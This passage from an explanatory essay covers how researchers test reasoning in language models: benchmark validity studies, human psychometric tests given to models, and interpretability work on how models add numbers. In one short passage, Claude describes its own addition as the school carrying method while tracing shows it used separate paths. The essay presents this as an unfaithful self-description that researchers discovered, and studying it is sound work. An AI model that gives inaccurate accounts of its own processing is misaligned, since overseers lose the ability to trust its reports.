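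The model's activations therefore contain information about what kind of change a puzzle requires, not only how the grids look. As with decoding from brain scans, this doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test this, the researchers propose shifting the activations of a "recolour" puzzle towards those of "move" puzzles and checking whether the model starts moving objects, but they haven't yet done so.

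### What other benchmarks measure

Unusually, ConceptARC's designers said which concept each puzzle was meant to test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard sets of questions used to compare language models. About 78 per cent of the benchmark papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

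They recommend testing separately for a benchmark's auxiliary demands, such as the output format that lowered Claude's ConceptARC score by 12 points. They also warn against reusing questions without checking what the questions leave out. For example, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it may not predict how well the model handles large numbers.

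Freiesleben, who defends the network account of validity, has a more ambitious proposal, which is to base the network for reasoning on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. The theory has three levels. The lowest level contains narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence. The middle level contains broad abilities, including reasoning and working memory. The top level is a general factor that explains why people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others.

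Researchers would first set out a network of expected relations between reasoning, particular tasks and other abilities. For example, reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. They would then build and check a test for each task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and see whether the scores of many models fit the network. If the scores don't fit, Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests before the network. He accepts that a theory of human abilities may not suit language models, but thinks that starting from it keeps "reasoning" close to what people normally mean by the word.

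On this proposal, the puzzle about the middle colour would be one small part of the evidence. A model that did well on ConceptARC but badly on number sequences and logical deductions would not count as a good reasoner. The proposal improves on naming a benchmark "reasoning" and reporting the score. It also makes the claim easier to refute, because the researcher has to say beforehand which correlations to expect.

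Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran a check of this kind on 53 models and 56 benchmarks, though they grouped the benchmarks by what they were meant to measure rather than by the human theory. A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark typically ranked the models about as similarly as two benchmarks from the same group did, so the rankings gave little reason to think that the two groups measured different things. The marking method mattered too, because benchmarks that used another language model to mark free-form answers tended to rank models similarly even when they were meant to measure different things.

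One of the benchmarks, BBQ, is supposed to measure social bias. For example, a model might read that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and be asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their scores on reasoning benchmarks than with their scores on other bias benchmarks.

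Correlations across models can also mislead because larger language models tend to do better on most tests, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children because both increase with age. Kearns (2026) found in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the common ability researchers extract from many benchmark scores is often little more than a proxy for model size. Reasoning and working memory could therefore correlate across models, as Freiesleben's network requires, even if no model used the same mechanism for both. Kearns proposes a statistical model that separates size from ability. This would make checking for this correlation more informative, but the result would still describe differences between models rather than the process inside any one of them.

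### Giving human tests to AI models

Researchers also give models tests that psychologists designed for people. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, by Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), compares this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number but a zero would not be evidence that the robot is dead.

Psychologists develop a test by studying how a particular group of people answers it. In a common model, the score on question $i$ is

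$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\xi$ is the attribute, such as extraversion, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the score depends on it, $\alpha_i$ is a baseline and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. If $\lambda_i$ is large for people but zero for language models, the question says something about a person's extraversion and nothing about a model's. A test has measurement invariance if test-takers with the same level of the attribute have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Without it, equal scores from a person and a model needn't mean the same thing.

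A model can get ordinary human scores on a personality test even if it ignores the questions. Suppose it answers 4 to every question, on a scale from 1 to 5. It gets 4 points for "I am talkative" and 2 for "I am quiet", which is scored in reverse. Its average is 3, which is within the range of human averages for the five main traits in one sample (2.89 to 3.66).

Real models do something similar. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers didn't group into five traits as people's do. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examines tests of sexism, racism and morality. A model could score low for sexism and still behave in a biased way, so the paper recommends checking scores against behaviour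 before relying on them.

Tests of ability are harder to pass by agreeing with everything because they have right answers, but they may still measure something different in a model than in a person. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) adapts a test of spatial working memory in which people have to keep track of information they can no longer see. The models get a record of the earlier steps in their prompt, so they still have to select and update the right information but don't have to hold it in memory. Researchers who used this version to check whether reasoning correlates with working memory in language models would be testing only part of the relationship that psychologists found in people.

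## How language models add two numbers

Benchmarks and psychological tests record only a model's answers. A researcher who has the weights can also record every activation between the question and the answer, and overwrite any of them. This should make hidden mechanisms much easier to find in a model than in a brain. Addition is a good test of this because nobody disputes the right answers and several groups have looked for the mechanism, sometimes in the same models.

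### Reading and replacing activations

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens, and a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's list separately. If the prompt is "36+59=", the model has to bring information about both numbers to the last token, the equals sign, where it predicts the answer.

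Probing applies the decoding method from brain imaging to a language model. Researchers train a classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from the activations at one layer. The simplest probes only compute a weighted sum of the activations.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a small model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model never saw the board or the rules. Simple probes did badly at predicting whether each square held a black or a white disc, but were almost perfect when a second team used them to predict whether the disc belonged to the player whose turn it was. A probe can therefore fail only because the researchers chose the wrong labels.

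A successful probe, like successful decoding, doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, the Othello researchers changed the activations so that they represented a square as the other colour. The model then chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

Patching is a more general experiment of this kind. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, ran a model on a problem such as "21 + 17 =" and stored its activations. They then ran it on "226 − 68 =", but replaced the output of one component with the stored output from the first problem. If that component matters, the model should become less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38. They measured the effect as the average of two relative changes. With invented numbers, if the probability of 158 falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and that of 38 rises from 0.01 to 0.03,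 the effect is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.8-0.4}{0.4}+\frac{0.03-0.01}{0.01}\right)=1.5.$$

Researchers repeat this for each component over many problems. They use the term "circuit" for the components that together account for most of the model's performance on the task.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin's group studied four open models, mainly Llama3-8B. Their probes could read the answer reliably only at the last token from layer 16 onwards, so they examined the MLP neurons there. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic.

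Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was very active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of answers in that range. One such neuron can't single out the answer, but several together can. For example, if one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another raises those from 140 to 165, and a third raises those ending in 8, only 158 is raised by all three.

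Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics" and concluded that the models used neither a general algorithm nor memorised sums. They matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to some type of heuristic. These labels are rough, because the researchers drew up the types by looking at the neurons and accepted a match if the problems that activated a neuron overlapped by more than 60 per cent with those the heuristic covered. But they also switched off the neurons for one heuristic at a time and measured the model's accuracy on problems that the heuristic did and didn't cover. This test makes their evidence stronger than the tuning curves in the microprocessor study, which only recorded when transistors switched.

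### Numbers as angles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. Nikankin's group had also used the first two. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0 per cent.

Kantamneni and Tegmark first examined how the models represent a single number. In GPT-J, some combinations of activations rose steadily as the number increased, while others repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. They described this as a helix, a line that circles as it rises. Their formula has nine terms, one for the number itself and a sine and a cosine for each of four periods (2, 5, 10 and 100).

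For the period of 10, a full turn is ten steps of 36°. The number 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°. A full turn returns to the same angle, so the result is 180°, the angle for 5. This gives the last digit of 6 + 9 without carrying.

The other periods help to narrow down the answer. Suppose the model scores each possible answer to 36 + 59 by how well its angle matches the correct one for each period, with 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the opposite direction:

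| Possible answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The angles can't distinguish 95 from 195, so the model would need something else to tell them apart, such as the part of the helix that rises with the number.

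To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in activations for the right one. Sometimes they used the original activations and sometimes only an approximation with nine terms. They measured how much each patch raised the score of the right answer, at the layer where it worked best:

| What they patched in | Addition | Multiplying by 1.5 |
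|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 8.34 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 5.16 |
| Standard statistical summary | 6.13 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 4.84 |

The helix was the best of the approximations for addition, but for multiplication it did worse than a summary that assumes nothing about angles. GPT-J therefore probably represents numbers in other ways too. A control helix, fitted to the numbers in a random order, had no such effect.

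They then traced the steps through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices for both numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices. Their guess is that the model uses identities such as

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y.$$

For 216° and 324°, the right-hand side is (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), which rounds to −1, the cosine of 180°. A network could get the same result another way, and other researchers have found small networks that use a different calculation for modular addition (addition that wraps round, like hours on a clock). The evidence that the model represents numbers as angles is therefore stronger than the evidence for how it adds them.

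### Tracing 36 + 59

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, Anthropic, March 2025) describes a method for following a model's whole calculation. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for the model's MLPs, made of up to 30 million units called features, of which only a few hundred are active at each token. The replacement for one small model chose the same next token as the original half the time, on varied prompts where the original had been right but not very confident.

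To study one prompt, they held the attention pattern fixed and added correction terms so that the replacement model's output exactly matched the original model's. Each feature's input was then a sum of contributions from earlier features, so they could draw a graph of which features influence which others. They removed the weak connections, grouped similar features by hand, and tested the result by changing those features in the original model.

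"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the sum at about 92, and another, of intermediate precision, also helps to estimate its size. A third path uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method works without carrying a one, whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum.

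When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6 or 9, the last-digit path shut down and the rough-size path stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features had the opposite effect. This double dissociation is more convincing than one from two injured patients because the researchers chose what to disrupt and could observe the effect on each later step. Without the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the 9 should then have given 92, as if it had added 6 to 6, but the model answered 91.

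Anthropic's researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced how it had computed 95 in that conversation, they found the same paths as before. Claude had presumably learned to describe addition from people's written explanations of the school method, and had separately learned to add. Its explanation resembles those of Nisbett and Wilson's volunteers, who gave plausible reasons for their choices without mentioning the actual influence.

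A mistake in the sum might not reveal the mechanism either. Someone who forgets to carry the one gets 85, but 85 is also the nearest number ending in 5 if the rough estimate is 89, and it is one of the closest alternatives in the table of angles. An answer of 105 would be more informative. Forgetting to carry couldn't produce it, because that always makes the answer too small, but a rough estimate or a noisy angle could, because either can be too high as easily as too low.

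Part of the mechanism follows from how the network is built. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a feature receives one contribution from each number and is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 supply the same four contributions, so the feature must also be active for at least one of these sums, although neither makes 5. A feature therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step, and the model needs intermediate features for particular pairs, like the one for 6 and 9. Pylyshyn had hoped to use knowledge of the mind's fixed machinery to limit theories of mental images in the same way.

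### Whether the accounts conflict

The heuristics account and the angle account both cover GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so they can't simply be about different models. They may describe some of the same neurons. Suppose a neuron's input follows a wave with a period of 10 that peaks when the sum ends in 5. The input is 1 for those sums and 0.81 for sums that end in 4 or 6. If the neuron activates only when its input is above 0.9, it responds to sums that end in 5 and no others. Nikankin's group could call this a heuristic about the last digit, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could call it reading an angle.

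Ameisen and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with both accounts, but they note that angles can't describe some important features, such as those for sums that start with 9.

The accounts also differ partly in their level of description. Ku and colleagues place patching and the study of artificial neurons at Marr's implementation level. A list of what each neuron responds to belongs at that level, whereas representing numbers as angles and adding the angles is an algorithm. This difference doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because Nikankin's group denied that the models use a single coherent algorithm.

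The main question is whether the model first builds a representation of the sum, which later layers then use, or whether many neurons push separately towards the right answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark found some evidence of such a representation in GPT-J. At the last token, a nine-term helix for the sum restored the right answer better at some layers than a 27-term statistical summary did. The effect was weaker in Llama3.1-8B. The model could still build a representation of the sum from many rough rules, and Ameisen's group did find simple heuristics feeding into more precise ones, an arrangement they called a "graph of heuristics".

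None of these accounts covers addition in general. The models in the angle experiments treat each number up to a few hundred as one token. A model that reads numbers one digit at a time, such as Gemma-2-9B, must also combine the digits. A reasoning model can write out a long sum in steps.

### How many explanations fit one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of this kind are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation would pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

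Researchers found 85 circuits that each still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in an average of 535.8 ways, for about 45,500 interpretations in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could be carrying them out. A match counted only if the algorithm predicted the output correctly every time the researchers swapped the relevant activations between two runs. They found 159 matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

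A network with a known mechanism makes it easier to see how two algorithms can both pass. Suppose an engineer builds one for the inputs $a$ and $b$. The first layer computes OR, AND and a copy of $a$. The second layer computes two differences, and the network answers 1 if they add up to more than a half:

| $a$, $b$ | OR | AND | Copy of $a$ | $a$ − AND | OR − $a$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
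| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who studies the first layer could propose the algorithm "OR but not AND". To test it, they run the network on the inputs 1 and 1 and replace the AND value with a 0 from another run. If the algorithm is right, the answer should change to 1, and it does, since (1 − 0) + (1 − 1) = 1. A researcher who studies the second layer could propose "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$", and this algorithm also passes every such test. In this network the two explanations are compatible because they describe successive layers of one calculation, but neither is the whole mechanism.

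Researchers can also use built networks to find out what a method misses. Suppose an engineer gives a network two identical neurons for "the sum ends in 5", and the next layer uses whichever is more active. Replacing the activation of one with a lower value doesn't change the output, because the next layer uses the other. A researcher who patches neurons one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the network fails when both are removed. Researchers could make the same mistake with language models, which often use several mechanisms in parallel.

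As Méloux and colleagues trained networks with wider hidden layers, from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but didn't solve the problem of multiple interpretations. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

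These totals probably overstate the number of distinct mechanisms, since two circuits can differ by a single connection that has no effect. But keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one. Nobody has shown that the same thing happens with addition in a language model, where checking every circuit is impossible. Méloux's group think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should have to explain why.

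How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux's group describe a related dispute. Makelov and colleagues warned that patching can activate pathways the model doesn't normally use, and so misrepresent its mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that their explanations still let researchers predict and control the model. That defence works for an engineer, but not for someone who wants to know which process produced an answer.

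Still, interventions rule out many more explanations than a model's answers alone can. In GPT-J, they provided evidence against the polynomial and the shuffled helix, and in Claude, they showed that two paths contribute separately to the answer.

### Beyond sums

The features for 6 + 9 are also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. A table of memorised sums wouldn't easily explain why the features for 6 + 9 also affect the prediction of a publication year.

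They also traced an inference with an unstated middle step. They described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had abdominal pain, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked the model which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia. The word "pre-eclampsia" wasn't in the prompt, but features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem. This is good evidence that the model used the diagnosis to choose the symptom. But it is a single textbook case, and the graph covers only part of what the model was doing.

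The method works less well when the important step happens in the model's attention. Ameisen's group asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because features marked B as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. In other cases, most of the graph was unexplained correction terms. The group could predict the effects of a change reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well after many layers.

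Logical arguments are closer to what people usually mean by reasoning. Beckmann and Queloz describe research that found a circuit for the logical form of simple arguments, and mechanisms that respond to the arguments' content and can outweigh that circuit. The model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd. Ku's group point out that people make a similar mistake, judging an argument valid more readily if they agree with its conclusion.

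### Whether mechanisms can show understanding

Beckmann and Queloz argue that such mechanisms can be evidence of understanding, which they define as grasping how things are connected. Their best example is a small network trained on addition that wraps round at 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers found that it had learned to add by calculating with angles, and that the final improvement came as training removed what it had memorised. In Beckmann and Queloz's view, the network had replaced many separate facts with the principle that connects them.

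They are more cautious about large language models, which they call a "motley mix" of memorised text, shortcuts and general procedures that all run at once. You can't tell from a correct answer which of these produced it. They think people therefore have less reason to trust a model than a person known to apply a principle, even if the model has a circuit for the same principle.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that researchers can identify mental states from internal findings alone. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes. To prepare a defence, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. A probe could find the same "true" signal in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary the evidence and the practical stakes and see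 when the behaviour changes. They take this approach from Krakauer's group, who asked the same of neuroscientists.

They are mostly concerned with beliefs, desires and intentions, but the work on addition supports them. Ameisen's group first labelled features from ordinary text in which they were active. One feature represented 6 + 9, but the group thought it meant "the sum ends in 5" and discovered the mistake only when it ran the model on all 10,000 sums. Nobody has such a complete list of reasoning problems, so similar mistakes about reasoning would be much harder to notice.

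This is a strong argument that researchers need behaviour to interpret what they find inside a model, but a weaker one for Friedman and Duede's further view that behaviour should be the larger part of the research. Claude's correct answers were compatible with carrying the one, and its own explanation described the wrong method. The researchers discovered the separate paths by looking inside the model, and then needed a carefully chosen set of sums to work out what each path did.
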